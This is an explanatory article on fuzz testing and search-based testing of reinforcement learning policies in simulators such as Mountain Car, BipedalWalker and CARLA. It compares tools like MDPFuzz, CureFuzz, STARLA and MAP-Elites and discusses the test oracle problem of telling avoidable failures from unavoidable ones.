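# Fuzz testing and the test oracle problem for sequential decision-making agents

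## What are fuzz testing, sequential policies and test oracles?

Fuzz testing, or fuzzing, tests software by running it on large numbers of automatically altered inputs and keeping the ones that make it fail. It began as a way to find crashes in ordinary programs. Researchers have since applied it to agents that make long series of decisions, such as a neural network that drives a simulated car or keeps a two-legged robot upright. They run the agent in thousands of slightly different situations and collect the runs that end in a collision or a fall.

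When a text editor crashes on opening a file, its code contains a mistake, but a decision-making agent can fail without having made one. If a simulated car hits a lorry that pulled out two metres ahead of it, for example, the collision may have been unavoidable. In software engineering, a test oracle is any procedure for deciding whether the behaviour seen in a test is correct. For decision-making agents, a good oracle is often harder to build than a good fuzzer.

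### Fuzzing an ordinary program

After seeing line noise on remote logins crash their programs, Miller and colleagues fed random characters, which they called "fuzz", to 88 UNIX utilities in 1990. *Multi-target Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing* (Ichikawa, 2025) reports that 25 to 33 per cent of the programs crashed or hung, because of defects such as buffer overflows (writing past the end of a block of memory) and unchecked return values.

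Random inputs rarely trigger a defect that occurs only under a specific condition. *Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing as Markov Chain* (Böhme, Pham and Roychoudhury, 2017) describes a toy program that reads four characters and crashes only on the input "bad!". The program checks the characters in order and stops at the first mismatch. Each character has 256 possible values, so there are about 4.3 billion possible inputs, and a fuzzer that picks among them at random will need roughly that many tries.

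A coverage-guided fuzzer does much better, because it watches which branches of the code each input exercises. It starts from a few stored inputs, the seeds, and repeats a short loop:

1. Choose a seed from the queue.
2. Decide how many mutated copies to make of it. Fuzzing researchers call this number the seed's energy.
3. Make the copies, by flipping bits, adding or subtracting small numbers, or deleting and inserting blocks, and run the program on each.
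4. Save every copy that crashes the program. If a copy does not crash it but takes a path through the code that no earlier input took, add that copy to the queue as a new seed. Throw the rest away.

On the toy program, an input that begins with "b" takes a new branch, so the fuzzer keeps it and then only has to find the "a". If each mutation replaces one of the four characters with one of 256 values, the right change turns up on average once in 4 × 256 = 1,024 tries. Four such steps take about 4,000 tries, assuming the fuzzer leaves each seed as soon as it has yielded the next one. A fuzzer that instead makes a fixed 65,536 mutated copies of every seed needs about 262,000 runs to reach the same crash, which is why fuzzing researchers put so much work into setting the energy well.

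All this depends on programmers expressing the logic of hand-written code as branches. Triggering a defect requires satisfying some chain of conditions, and reaching a new branch is a sign of progress along such a chain. Testers also assume that inputs that run the same code will produce much the same behavior, so they can test one input in place of the rest.

### Agents that decide step by step

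The Markov decision process is the standard formal description of a task with many successive decisions. *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (Mazouni and Gotlieb, 2024) defines it as a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T that gives the probability of each next state after an action, and a reward function R that returns a number after every action. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state.

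The Farama Foundation's *Mountain Car* is an example small enough to write out. A car sits in a valley and has to reach a flag on the hill to its right. The state is two numbers, a position between −1.2 and 0.6 and a velocity between −0.07 and 0.07. There are three actions: accelerate left (0), do nothing (1) and accelerate right (2). Each step follows two equations:

new velocity = velocity + 0.001 × (action − 1) − 0.0025 × cos(3 × position)

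new position = position + new velocity

The car starts at rest between −0.6 and −0.4, near the bottom of the valley. It receives a reward of −1 for every step, and a run ends when it reaches the flag at 0.5 or after 200 steps. The engine is too weak to drive the car straight up the hill. At position 0, for instance, gravity reduces the velocity by 0.0025 at each step, and full throttle adds only 0.001. The car has to go backwards up the left slope first and use the speed it gains coming back down.

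A policy, written π, is the rule an agent uses to choose an action in each state. It is often a neural network, but it can also be a simple rule such as "always accelerate right" or "accelerate in whichever direction the car is already rolling". Following a policy from a starting state produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions in that run.

To compare policies one needs a score for how well each does from a given state. The value function V^π(s) is the average total reward that policy π collects when it starts from state s:

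V^π(s) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ]

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, E is the average over any randomness in the task, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. V*(s) is the best value that any policy can achieve from s. In Mountain Car, with γ set to 1, the value is minus the number of steps the run takes. "Always accelerate right" scores −200 from every ordinary start, because the car stalls partway up the slope, rolls back and keeps rocking back and forth without getting near the flag. V* is harder to work out, but it is easy to bound. From position −0.5 the flag is a distance of 1.0 away and the car can cover at most 0.07 per step, so every policy needs at least 15 steps and V* is at most −15. The true value is well below that, because the car has to swing back and forth to reach the flag.

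Many environments are random, so V^π is an average, and one bad run from a state may be bad luck. *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026), which describes a software tool for testing policies, distinguishes the state from the observation, the part of the state that the agent receives. A policy that cannot see round a corner may fail where one that sees the full state would not, so V* can depend on whether it includes policies that see the full state.

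### Test inputs and coverage for a policy

A test of a policy sets the environment to some starting point, lets the agent act until the run ends, and passes the result to an oracle. The test input can be just the initial state, as in Mountain Car, but it is often a whole environment configuration. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) uses 15 numbers for a walking robot, some of which describe the terrain, and 66 for a driving simulator, which set the route, the weather and the positions of other vehicles. The input can also be a sequence of events during the run, such as when another driver brakes or which way the wind gusts at each step. Mutation makes small changes to these numbers or events, and the altered task may be impossible for any agent.

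The fuzzing loop adapts easily to such inputs, but branch coverage does not. A neural network is essentially a series of matrix multiplications with a simple operation applied to each number in between. *TensorFuzz* (2018), an early attempt to fuzz neural networks, points out that a network will often execute the same lines and take the same branches on quite different inputs, while its outputs vary in interesting ways. A driving policy, for example, runs the same code whether it steers left or right. In *DeepXplore* (2017), ten randomly picked inputs were enough to execute 100 per cent of the code of every network in the experiment, so a fuzzer looking for new branches would have found none after those ten.

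*DeepXplore* proposed measuring neuron coverage, the share of a network's units that the inputs activate, instead of counting lines of code. Neuron coverage never rose above 34 per cent on the same ten inputs, so further tests could still increase it. This does not show that increasing it finds defects. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) argues that neuron coverage does not fully exercise the logic implicit in a network. It also argues that adversarial inputs, which are altered slightly to fool the network, break the old assumption that inputs with the same coverage behave alike. Testers can also measure the states a policy passes through during a run, and most fuzzers for policies do this.

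### Test oracles

Coverage only guides the search, so a fuzzer also needs a test oracle to decide which runs went wrong. The term "test oracle" dates from work by William Howden in 1978, according to *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey of 694 publications by Barr, Harman and colleagues. They define an oracle as a partial function from what happened in a test to true or false, so it can accept the behaviour, reject it, or give no answer. They also define the ground truth, a hypothetical oracle that always gives the right answer. A real oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. In general, no real oracle is both sound and complete.

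The oracle problem is the difficulty of telling correct behaviour from incorrect for a given input. Elaine Weyuker, whose 1982 paper is the usual reference for it, called some programs "non-testable" because people write them to find an answer nobody knows, so their output can't be checked against it.

Fuzzers of ordinary software avoid this problem by using what Barr and colleagues call an implicit oracle, a rule that can be applied without knowing what the program is for. For example, a program that tries to read memory it isn't allowed to access is almost certainly defective. Because this rule applies to every input, a fuzzer can generate millions of nonsense inputs without needing the correct output for any of them. Exceptions are rare, though Barr and colleagues mention systems designed to find crashes, where a crash may be welcome.

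Crashes work so well as an oracle because a correct program can always reject bad input. However malformed the file, the program could have checked its length and printed an error message, so the tester can treat every memory crash as avoidable without proving it case by case. A policy in a simulator must act in whatever situation it is given, and some situations make failure unavoidable. If a tester shortens the Mountain Car limit from 200 steps to 14, no policy can succeed from a starting position of −0.5, so the tester learns nothing about the policy under test when it fails. "Reject any run that ends in failure" is therefore an incomplete oracle in Barr and colleagues' sense, because it rejects some runs in which the policy did everything possible. It is also unsound, because it accepts a run in which a driving policy overtakes on a blind bend and happens to meet nobody.

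Earlier work on testing agents searched only for sequences of environment events that lead to a failure. In *Debugging a Policy*, Steinmetz, Fiser and colleagues object that the policy is not to blame if those events made the failure unavoidable, so such testing makes sense only where failures are avoidable by design.

Judging by eye which situations are solvable is also unreliable. Kang and colleagues fix the car's initial velocity in their Mountain Car tests to avoid inputs they consider invalid, such as starting at the bottom of the valley with zero velocity. But the standard task starts every run at zero velocity, from a range of positions that includes the lowest point of the valley, at about −0.52. The car can get out from there by swinging back and forth.

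A failure is a run that meets a stated failure condition, such as a collision or an unreached goal, whatever the cause. A bug is a state from which the policy does worse than some other policy could. A fault is a single decision that takes the agent from a state where it can guarantee avoiding failure to one where it no longer can. If a car enters a bend too fast and leaves the road four seconds later, the run is a failure, the decision not to brake before the bend is the fault, and the state on the approach, where braking would still have worked, is a bug. Usage in the literature is looser, and many papers call any failure a "crash", even a Mountain Car run that ran out of time without a collision.

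### Testing without knowing the right answer

Software testers have long relied on comparisons when no direct oracle exists. One option is a pseudo-oracle, a second version of the program that a different team writes independently. If the two versions give different outputs for the same input, at least one is wrong.

Metamorphic testing needs only one program. The tester states a metamorphic relation, a rule about how the results on two related inputs must compare. Barr and colleagues give the example of a program p that computes the exponential function eˣ. The tester may not know e to the power 0.3, but does know that eˣ × e⁻ˣ = 1, so p(0.3) × p(−0.3) should equal 1. Gross and colleagues give the general form, in which whenever inputs x and y satisfy some relation r_i, the outputs P(x) and P(y) must satisfy a relation r_o. The tester can then generate several follow-up tests from one test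 input, each with its own check. The relations need not be numerical, and people have used them to test search engines, where a narrower query should not return more pages than a broader one.

Passing such a check proves little, because a broken program that returned 1 for every input would also satisfy the exponential relation. A violation does prove a defect if the relation follows from what the program is supposed to do, but this is harder to be sure of for a policy than for a mathematical function. For example, Gross and colleagues suggest doubling the gravity for an agent that lands a spaceship and checking that it uses more thrust. But an agent that hovers wastefully under normal gravity might come straight down under double gravity and land well with less total thrust. The check would count this better landing as an error.

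## How do coverage-guided fuzzers look for failures?

Most fuzzers for policies keep a mutated starting state as a new seed if it leads to a trajectory unlike those in earlier tests. They differ mainly in how they measure novelty.

Later work usually builds on *MDPFuzz* (Pang, Yuan and Wang, 2021) or uses it for comparison. This black-box fuzzer records the states and total reward of each run, but has no access to the policy's weights or the simulator's transition function.

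### Mutating only the start of a run

Earlier testers of neural networks usually changed a single input, for instance by adding rain to a photograph of a road, and looked for a change in the output. Pang and colleagues argue that this works badly for a policy. Altering one frame in the middle of a drive breaks the continuity of the scene, so a failure that follows may not be possible on a real road. A changed output also does not reliably indicate a failure, because the policy has many later steps to correct itself. To test this, they ran a driving policy 1,000 times in CARLA, a driving simulator, for 100 frames at a time, and forced the steering hard left or hard right in randomly chosen frames. No run ended in a collision when they overrode one frame in a hundred, but 11.5 per cent did when they overrode half the frames.

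MDPFuzz changes only the initial state, and it counts a run as a failure only if something concrete goes wrong, such as a collision or a fall. In CARLA, the initial state is the positions and angles of 100 vehicles, including the one the policy drives. In BipedalWalker, where a two-legged robot crosses rough ground, it is the sequence of ground types ahead. Pang and colleagues restrict the mutations to keep the task possible. For example, the robot always starts on 20 frames of flat ground, and a flat stretch separates any two obstacles.

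MDPFuzz therefore cannot introduce an event in the middle of a run. If a policy fails only when the car in front brakes at a particular moment, the fuzzer finds the failure only if it happens to try a starting arrangement that leads to that braking. Pang and colleagues accept that they may miss some defects this way.

### From seed to mutant

MDPFuzz begins by drawing random initial states from the range that the environment allows, which took two hours in the main experiments. It runs the policy from each one and stores the state as a seed, together with its total reward, a density (explained below) and a sensitivity. The sensitivity serves as the seed's energy. To compute it, the fuzzer nudges the initial state s by a small random amount Δs, runs the policy again, and divides the change in total reward by the size of the nudge:

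sensitivity(s) = |r − r_Δ| / ‖Δs‖

Here r is the total reward from s, and r_Δ is the total reward from s + Δs. Suppose a Mountain Car policy needs 110 steps from position −0.50 and 130 from −0.51, which gives total rewards of −110 and −130. The sensitivity at −0.50 is 20 / 0.01 = 2,000. If the policy needs 110 steps from −0.45 and 111 from −0.46, the sensitivity at −0.45 is 100. MDPFuzz picks seeds with probability proportional to sensitivity, so it is twenty times as likely to pick −0.50 as −0.45.

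The reasoning is that where a nudge changes the result a lot, a mutation may be enough to make the run fail. But the estimate uses only one nudge and ignores direction, so a nudge that saves 20 steps raises the sensitivity as much as one that adds 20. Chance can also inflate the estimate. Mazouni and Gotlieb note that BipedalWalker and CARLA have their own randomness, so two runs may earn different rewards even if the nudge made no difference.

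Once it has picked a seed, MDPFuzz applies a small random change, keeps the result within the permitted range and runs the policy from there. If the run fails, the mutant goes on the list of failures. If it does not fail, MDPFuzz adds the mutant to the pool of seeds when at least one of these conditions holds:

- its total reward is lower than that of the seed it came from;
- the density of its trajectory is below a threshold τ, which Pang and colleagues set to 0.01.

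It throws all other mutants away.

The reward condition steers the search toward lower rewards. A Mountain Car seed that takes 110 steps may yield a mutant that takes 130, which may yield one that takes 170, until the car runs out of time at 200. Such a chain can get stuck at a seed where every small change improves the result. The density condition lets the search continue from other seeds, because it admits ones whose reward has not fallen. A failing mutant does not return to the pool, but the seed that produced it stays there and may well have a high sensitivity. MDPFuzz can therefore keep producing near-copies of a failure it has already found.

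In one of the CARLA failures, the policy's car starts at rest, away from all other vehicles and buildings. The policy accelerates without steering, and the car hits a fence after five seconds.

### Scoring a trajectory by its density

A fuzzer can tell whether a trajectory is new by measuring its distance from every stored trajectory. Pang and colleagues timed this on CARLA runs of 100 states, each with 17 numbers. Checking one new trajectory took about 5 seconds with 100 stored trajectories and 157 seconds with 3,000. MDPFuzz instead fits a probability distribution to the trajectories so far and computes its density at the new one. This took 0.25 seconds, regardless of the number of earlier trajectories.

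A distribution over whole trajectories would need 1,700 dimensions here, but the Markov property makes a much smaller one sufficient. With the policy fixed, each state depends only on the state before it. The density of a trajectory is therefore the density of its first state, multiplied at every step by the density of the next state given the current one. That conditional density equals the density of the pair divided by the density of the current state alone. For a trajectory of M states this gives

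density = p(s₀) × ∏ p(s_t, s_{t+1}) / p(s_t), with t running from 0 to M − 2

MDPFuzz thus needs only two distributions, one over single states (17 dimensions) and one over pairs of consecutive states (34 dimensions). It estimates each with a Gaussian mixture model, a weighted sum of K bell curves:

p(x) = φ₁ N(x; μ₁, Σ₁) + … + φ_K N(x; μ_K, Σ_K)

Each N is a bell-shaped density with centre μ and spread Σ, and the weights φ add up to 1. Pang and colleagues use ten of these densities in each mixture. The weighted sum is high for states that come up often and low for rare ones.

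In a simple example of the formula, the state is a single number, a car's distance in metres to the right of the lane's centre, and each mixture has just one curve. In earlier tests, the positions had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and consecutive positions had a correlation of 0.8 because cars usually move sideways gradually. Trajectory A drifts back towards the centre, and trajectory B swerves from side to side.

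| | A: 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 | B: 0.5, −1.0, 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| p(s₀) | 0.352 | 0.352 |
| p(s₀, s₁) / p(s₀) | 0.234 / 0.352 ≈ 0.665 | 0.0154 / 0.352 ≈ 0.0437 |
| p(s₁, s₂) / p(s₁) | 0.245 / 0.368 ≈ 0.665 | 0.00179 / 0.242 ≈ 0.0074 |
| Density | 0.156 | 0.00011 |

The density of B is more than a thousand times lower than A's. With τ set to 0.01, MDPFuzz keeps B as a seed and discards A, unless A has lowered the reward. Every position in B is within one standard deviation of the centre, but the jumps between positions are rare, and the mixture over pairs detects them.

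When MDPFuzz finds a trajectory of low density, it updates both mixtures so that similar trajectories will no longer count as new. The standard fitting method, expectation-maximisation, would start again from all the data each time. Pang and colleagues use an incremental version, which they call DynEM. For each curve it stores three running averages: the curve's weight, the weighted average of the states, and the weighted average of the products of their components. These are enough to recompute the curve's centre and spread. Each new state x shifts them slightly, so that for the states themselves

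new average = 0.99 × old average + 0.01 × w × x

where w measures how much that curve contributes to the density at x. In an illustration that Pang and colleagues give, a trajectory with a density of 0.008 falls below the threshold and enters the pool. After the update, trajectories like it have a density of about 0.048, and from then on they can enter only by lowering the reward.

The threshold is a weak point because a density, unlike a probability, depends on the units of the state, and it also depends on the length of the run. In the example above, no step can contribute a factor larger than 0.665, so even the most ordinary run of 100 states would have a density of about 10⁻¹⁸ and would count as new. If the positions were in kilometres, every factor would be a thousand times larger, and A and B would both be far above the threshold. Mazouni and Gotlieb found that the released code caps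 each ratio at 1, which stops long products from becoming very large but not from shrinking towards zero. Pang and colleagues list the ability to lengthen runs in the middle of a campaign as an advantage, but a fixed τ would set a different standard for novelty after the change.

### Prediction error in place of density

*Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents CureFuzz, a fuzzer that keeps the overall loop but replaces the mixtures with two small neural networks. The target network T has random weights that never change, so it turns each state into an arbitrary list of numbers. CureFuzz trains the predictor network P to reproduce those numbers on every state that comes up in a test. P's error is small on the kinds of state it has been trained on and large on others. CureFuzz uses the squared error ‖T(s) − P(s)‖² as a state's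 novelty, and the average over all states in a run as the run's novelty. Reinforcement learning researchers invented this technique, random network distillation, to reward agents for exploring, hence the "curiosity" in the title.

CureFuzz scores each state separately rather than in pairs. Trajectory B in the example passes only through ordinary positions, so CureFuzz would give it a low novelty score, although MDPFuzz rates it as very rare. If the state also included the car's sideways speed, both scores would reflect the swerve. CureFuzz should therefore be better at finding failures in which the policy gets into a condition that no earlier test reached than failures that consist of familiar states in an unusual order.

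Novelty also affects which seeds CureFuzz picks. It selects each seed with probability proportional to an energy with three terms:

energy = e^(−aR) + e^(bN) + cD

R is the total reward of the seed's run and N is its novelty. D is the distance between the final states of that run and a second run from a slightly nudged start. The constants a, b and c set the balance between the three. He and colleagues call D "robustness", although a high value means that a small nudge greatly changes where the run ends. D resembles the sensitivity in MDPFuzz but catches different cases. For example, if a nudge makes a car finish in another lane with the same reward, D is above zero even though the sensitivity is zero.

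Under this formula, a poor reward directly raises a seed's chance of selection, whereas MDPFuzz uses the reward itself only to decide whether to keep a mutant. The exponential can make this effect very strong. With a at 0.1, a Mountain Car seed that takes 190 steps has a reward term about 3,000 times as large as one that takes 110. The conditions for keeping a mutant have the same form as in MDPFuzz. Its reward must be lower than that of the seed it came from, or its novelty must exceed a preset threshold.

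### Stopping a run before it ends

MDPFuzz and CureFuzz score a trajectory after the run ends, when the simulation time has already been used. SeqDivFuzz, which Wang and colleagues presented in 2023, scores it during the run. According to Kang and colleagues, the tool keeps a sample of "golden" state sequences from earlier tests. A Siamese network, which passes two inputs through the same weights and compares the results, estimates how similar the current sequence is to each of them. SeqDivFuzz then takes a vote over these comparisons to decide whether the current sequence is too similar to earlier ones. If it is, the tool abandons the run and moves on to another test.

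This favours failures in runs that look different early on. It will probably do badly on a run that resembles earlier ones for most of its length and then goes wrong in a new way. For example, a car that approaches a bend slightly too fast may follow nearly the same path as a hundred safe runs until it leaves the road, and SeqDivFuzz may have stopped the test by then.

IIFuzzing, the tool presented in *Fuzz Testing for Sequential Decision-making Model with Intervening Inert Sequences* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), also stops runs early, but because it predicts that they will not end in failure. It bases these predictions on patterns it has learned in the sequence of interactions and actions, and calls such runs "inert". It will therefore stop even an unusual run if it looks safe, and continue a familiar one if it looks dangerous. It should find failures that give some recognisable warning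 more readily than failures that look like safe runs until late on.

### Generating tests instead of mutating them

*Generative model-based testing on decision-making policies* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2023) replaces the mutation step with a diffusion model that generates the test cases. A diffusion model learns to remove noise added to real examples, and it can then turn pure noise into new examples of the same kind. Li and colleagues use one partly because it adapts to different kinds of test input and helps keep the tests valid. Randomly changing the coordinates of 100 vehicles may put two of them in the same place, but a model that has learned what normal arrangements look like should do this less often.

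On its own, such a model would produce mostly ordinary tests, so Li and colleagues steer it towards tests that end in novel states. According to Kang and colleagues, Li's team trains the model on normal runs and then fine-tunes it, using the novelty of each run's final state as the reward.

He and colleagues object that this score uses only the last state of a run, which may pass through hundreds. It does not distinguish between two cars that hit the same wall at the same speed, even if one skidded there and the other never braked. The generator should be better at finding failures with unusual endings. In a game where three agents have to reach landmarks without colliding, He and colleagues plotted the agents' positions in the failures each tool found. The positions in the diffusion generator's failures were mostly near the edge of the permitted area, while those in CureFuzz's failures were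 more spread out.

### What a test costs

How much a fuzzer's scoring time matters depends on how long the simulator takes. He and colleagues measured the analysis time per test, excluding simulation, and found that MDPFuzz needed between 0.03 and 0.99 seconds depending on the task, while CureFuzz needed between 0.005 and 0.011. Both are small in CARLA, where a test can take around 20 seconds. Scoring time matters more for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, because its simulator is very fast. Pang and colleagues tested about 161,500 mutants in 12 hours on that task, or one every 0.27 seconds, and He and colleagues measured MDPFuzz's analysis time on it at 0.23 seconds. The two groups used different machines, but computing densities probably took most of the 0.27 seconds.

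Kang and colleagues ran all these tools except IIFuzzing for 12 hours on the same hardware, using an updated version of MDPFuzz. Dividing the 12 hours by the number of tests gives the average number of seconds per test, including simulation.

| Method | Mountain Car | BipedalWalker | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 0.07 | 0.10 | 18.2 |
| MDPFuzz (updated) | 0.10 | 0.12 | 22.6 |
| CureFuzz | 0.50 | 0.49 | 19.5 |
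| SeqDivFuzz | 0.50 | 5.8 | 20.9 |
| Diffusion generator | 0.17 | 0.43 | 18.2 |

Random testing does no scoring, so its row shows roughly how long the simulation takes. CureFuzz adds about 0.4 seconds per test on the two cheaper tasks, which is hard to reconcile with the hundredth of a second that He and colleagues measured. Kang and colleagues attribute the added time to training the predictor network.

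SeqDivFuzz is the most surprising case because it is meant to save time. In BipedalWalker, a random test takes a tenth of a second and a SeqDivFuzz test takes nearly six seconds, so the comparisons take far more time than early stopping could save. SeqDivFuzz also ran fewer tests than random testing in CARLA, even though each abandoned run there saves seconds of simulation. He and colleagues left the diffusion generator out of their timings because it retrains its model at every iteration. This overhead is noticeable on tasks that simulate quickly and disappears in CARLA.

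### Why look for unfamiliar runs?

MDPFuzz, CureFuzz, SeqDivFuzz and the diffusion generator all seek novel behaviour because their designers assume it is more likely to fail. (IIFuzzing instead tries to predict failure directly.) He and colleagues defend the assumption by analogy with ordinary software, where similar tests tend to reveal the same defects. Another argument is that a policy gets less practice in rare situations during training, so it should handle them worse.

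However, these scores measure how far a run is from the fuzzer's earlier tests, not from the policy's training data. At the start of a campaign, nearly every run scores as unfamiliar, including runs through situations the policy encountered thousands of times in training.

Pang and colleagues recorded which neurons in the policy networks were active during failing, normal and randomly mutated runs, and projected the patterns onto two dimensions. The failing runs formed a separate group, while the randomly mutated ones mostly mixed with the normal ones. They take this to mean that MDPFuzz reaches parts of the policy's logic that random mutation does not. But a policy that is about to hit a wall receives unusual inputs however it got there, so the separation does not show that searching for unusual runs finds such failures any faster.

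The assumption also combines the claim that unfamiliar runs fail more often than familiar ones with the claim that they fail in a greater variety of ways. The second could be true without the first, but a tester who wants many failures needs the first to be true. A tester can check both directly by running the same fuzzer for the same amount of time with and without the novelty score, then comparing the number and kinds of failures it finds.

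## How do search-based methods steer a policy towards failure?

Search-based testing treats finding a failure as an optimisation problem. The tester chooses a fitness function that scores how close a run came to failing, and an algorithm looks for tests that improve that score. A fuzzer guided by a novelty score, by contrast, can produce thousands of unusual runs that the policy handles well.

The simplest method is to search for tests in which the policy earns a low total reward. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of tests and repeatedly combines and mutates the best of them. The tests are environment settings such as the agents' starting positions. A low reward does not show whether one agent acted badly or several agents made choices that did not fit together. Some failures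 can even increase the reward. For example, a car that ignores stop signs may earn more by arriving sooner.

### Breeding whole runs

That example comes from Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2022), in *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, who therefore combine reward with other signals. Their tool, STARLA, runs a genetic algorithm on whole trajectories and tries to minimise three numbers:

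- the total reward;
- one minus the predicted probability that the run contains a failure;
- the policy's certainty, which is the average gap between the probability of the action it chose and that of the runner-up.

Certainty matters because a small change to the situation can flip a decision that the policy was unsure about.

To predict failures, STARLA first groups similar states by their Q-values. A Q-value is the total reward the agent expects if it takes a given action in a given state. STARLA divides each Q-value by a constant d and rounds up, then groups states whose results match for every action. With d at 1, a state with Q-values of 41.2 for "left" and 43.7 for "right" falls in the same group as one with 41.9 and 43.1. In Cart-Pole, where a cart has to balance a pole, this reduced about 250,000 states to 1,035 groups. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees,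 then predicts failure from the groups that a run visits. Its precision and recall on held-out runs were 97 per cent in Cart-Pole and 99 per cent in a modified Mountain Car, where leaving the track on the left counts as a failure.

STARLA combines two runs by finding a point where both pass through the same group of states and swapping the parts that follow. It does not simulate the result, which saves time but can produce a run that could never happen. Mutation slightly changes one state in the middle of a run, for example by altering the angle of the pole, and lets the policy continue from there. After at most ten generations, STARLA executes the candidates and discards those that the policy does not reproduce.

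This last check is lenient. If the policy picks a different action from the one in the candidate, STARLA shows it the candidate's state instead of the real one and continues if the policy now picks the expected action. Zolfagharian and colleagues argue that real sensors are noisy too, and report that the two states had a cosine distance below 0.25 in 94 per cent of such cases in Cart-Pole. But a cosine distance of 0.25 allows an angle of 41 degrees between the two state vectors, and the measure ignores the vectors' lengths. Some of these failures may therefore show only that the policy fails when it gets false information about its state.

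With 5,441 runs in Cart-Pole, STARLA found 2,367 failures on average and random testing found 1,789. With 2,948 runs in Mountain Car, the figures were 466 and 390. These counts leave out 1,500 random runs that STARLA needs to start. Including them reduces its lead from 32 to 25 per cent in Cart-Pole and from 19 to 11 per cent in Mountain Car. The comparison also counts runs rather than time, and Zolfagharian and colleagues accept that random testing might do better where simulation is fast.

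Only 16 per cent of the runs that STARLA executed in Mountain Car were failures, although its predictor was 99 per cent accurate on held-out runs. Splicing probably creates many runs that the predictor classifies as failures but the policy would never carry out.

The predictor's training data is another weak point, because part of it was collected while the policy was still learning. *DreamTest* (2026), which presents a newer failure predictor, warns that the finished policy may no longer fail where it failed during training, and that a search starting from known failures may just rediscover them. It therefore reruns each configuration with the final policy and counts only new failures. Under these rules, searches using DreamTest's predictor found more new failures on average than the alternatives on all three benchmarks.

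Zolfagharian and colleagues also train decision trees to describe when the policy fails. One rule for Cart-Pole describes a cart near the right edge of the track with the pole leaning strongly to the right. They write that the agent "has no choice" but to push right and cross the edge. If so, the policy made its mistake before it reached the state the rule describes. But they do not count a fallen pole as a failure, so the policy might still have avoided failure by letting the pole drop.

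### Keeping the worst run of each kind

A search that minimises reward can end up returning a hundred versions of the same crash. Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024), in *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this with quality-diversity optimisation, which looks for the worst run within each type of behaviour. The tester first chooses two numbers that describe how a run went. For Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, these are the craft's horizontal position and vertical speed when it first touches the ground. They form the axes of a grid of 50 by 50 cells, and an algorithm called MAP-Elites fills the grid as follows:

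1. Pick stored initial states and mutate them.
2. Run the policy from each one, and record its total reward and the cell it falls into.
3. If the cell is empty, store the run there. If it is occupied, keep whichever run has the lower reward.

At the end, the tester picks out the runs in the grid that meet the failure condition. Mazouni and colleagues also tried Novelty Search, which looks for new behaviour and ignores reward. They ran 5,000 tests with each method and compared the number of failures with that from random testing.

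| | MAP-Elites | Novelty Search | MDPFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | up to +206% | up to +152% | about the same |
| BipedalWalker | +30% | +56% | +17% |
| Taxi (driving passengers on a grid) | up to +12% | −23% | −27% |

MAP-Elites was the only method that beat random testing on every task. Novelty Search did better still in BipedalWalker, but its results varied a lot between repetitions and depended heavily on the choice of axes. With other pairs of measurements in BipedalWalker, it ranged from 90 per cent more failures than random testing to about 20 per cent fewer. MAP-Elites always stayed at least 11.5 per cent ahead. Novelty is therefore a risky guide by itself, at least on these small tasks. (Kang and colleagues also included quality-diversity testing in their comparison of fuzzers.)

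The axes also determine which failures count as different. In Lunar Lander, MAP-Elites covered 189 per cent more cells with failing runs than random testing did, yet the final states of those runs were up to 30 per cent closer together. Mazouni and colleagues suggest that the craft touched down in many different places and then slid into the same edge of the terrain. A developer would therefore count many different failures when fixing the landing but few when fixing the slide.

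MAP-Elites does not check whether any policy could have avoided a failure. In BipedalWalker, Mazouni and colleagues rely on the gaps between obstacles to keep every course passable. That argument does not apply to Lunar Lander, where a strong enough initial push might send the craft out of view whatever the policy did.

*Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) addresses the same problem with PRT, a method that needs less computation. PRT spreads out its tests and by default favours the edges of the permitted range, on the assumption that agents will fail there. It was consistently among the quickest of five methods to find a first failure, and its tests were the most diverse. However, tasks at the edges of the range may also be the most likely to be impossible.

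### Searching for the most likely failure

Adaptive stress testing controls the environment's random events, which all the previous methods leave to chance. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) trains a second agent, the adversary, to choose disturbances, such as gusts of wind or the movements of other drivers, that make the system under test fail.

An adversary with this much power can nearly always succeed, for example by making an oncoming car swerve at the last moment. Lee and colleagues therefore look for the most likely path to failure. If xₜ is the disturbance at step t and p(xₜ | sₜ) is its likelihood in state sₜ, the adversary tries to maximise

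p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × p(x₂ | s₂) × …

over all runs that end in failure. It receives log p(xₜ | sₜ) at every step, so that adding up its rewards has the same effect as multiplying the likelihoods. At the end it receives a bonus if the run failed, or a penalty of −d if it did not, where d measures how far the run was from failing.

Suppose that two ten-second runs both end in a collision. In one, the driver ahead brakes gently every second, with a probability of 0.5 each time. In the other, the driver behaves normally for nine seconds, with a probability of 0.9 for each second, and then makes a one-in-a-million swerve. The braking run has a probability of about 0.001, and the logarithms of its ten step probabilities add up to −6.9. The swerving run has a probability of about 0.0000004 and a total of −14.8, so the adversary ranks the braking run higher.

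The search relies heavily on the penalty d to reach a failure. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, point out that without such a measure the adversary may learn to choose only likely events and never cause a failure. They use go-explore, an algorithm for tasks with sparse rewards, and find collisions between a car and a pedestrian without telling the adversary how far apart the two are. Other reinforcement learning methods found no collisions in some of these scenarios.

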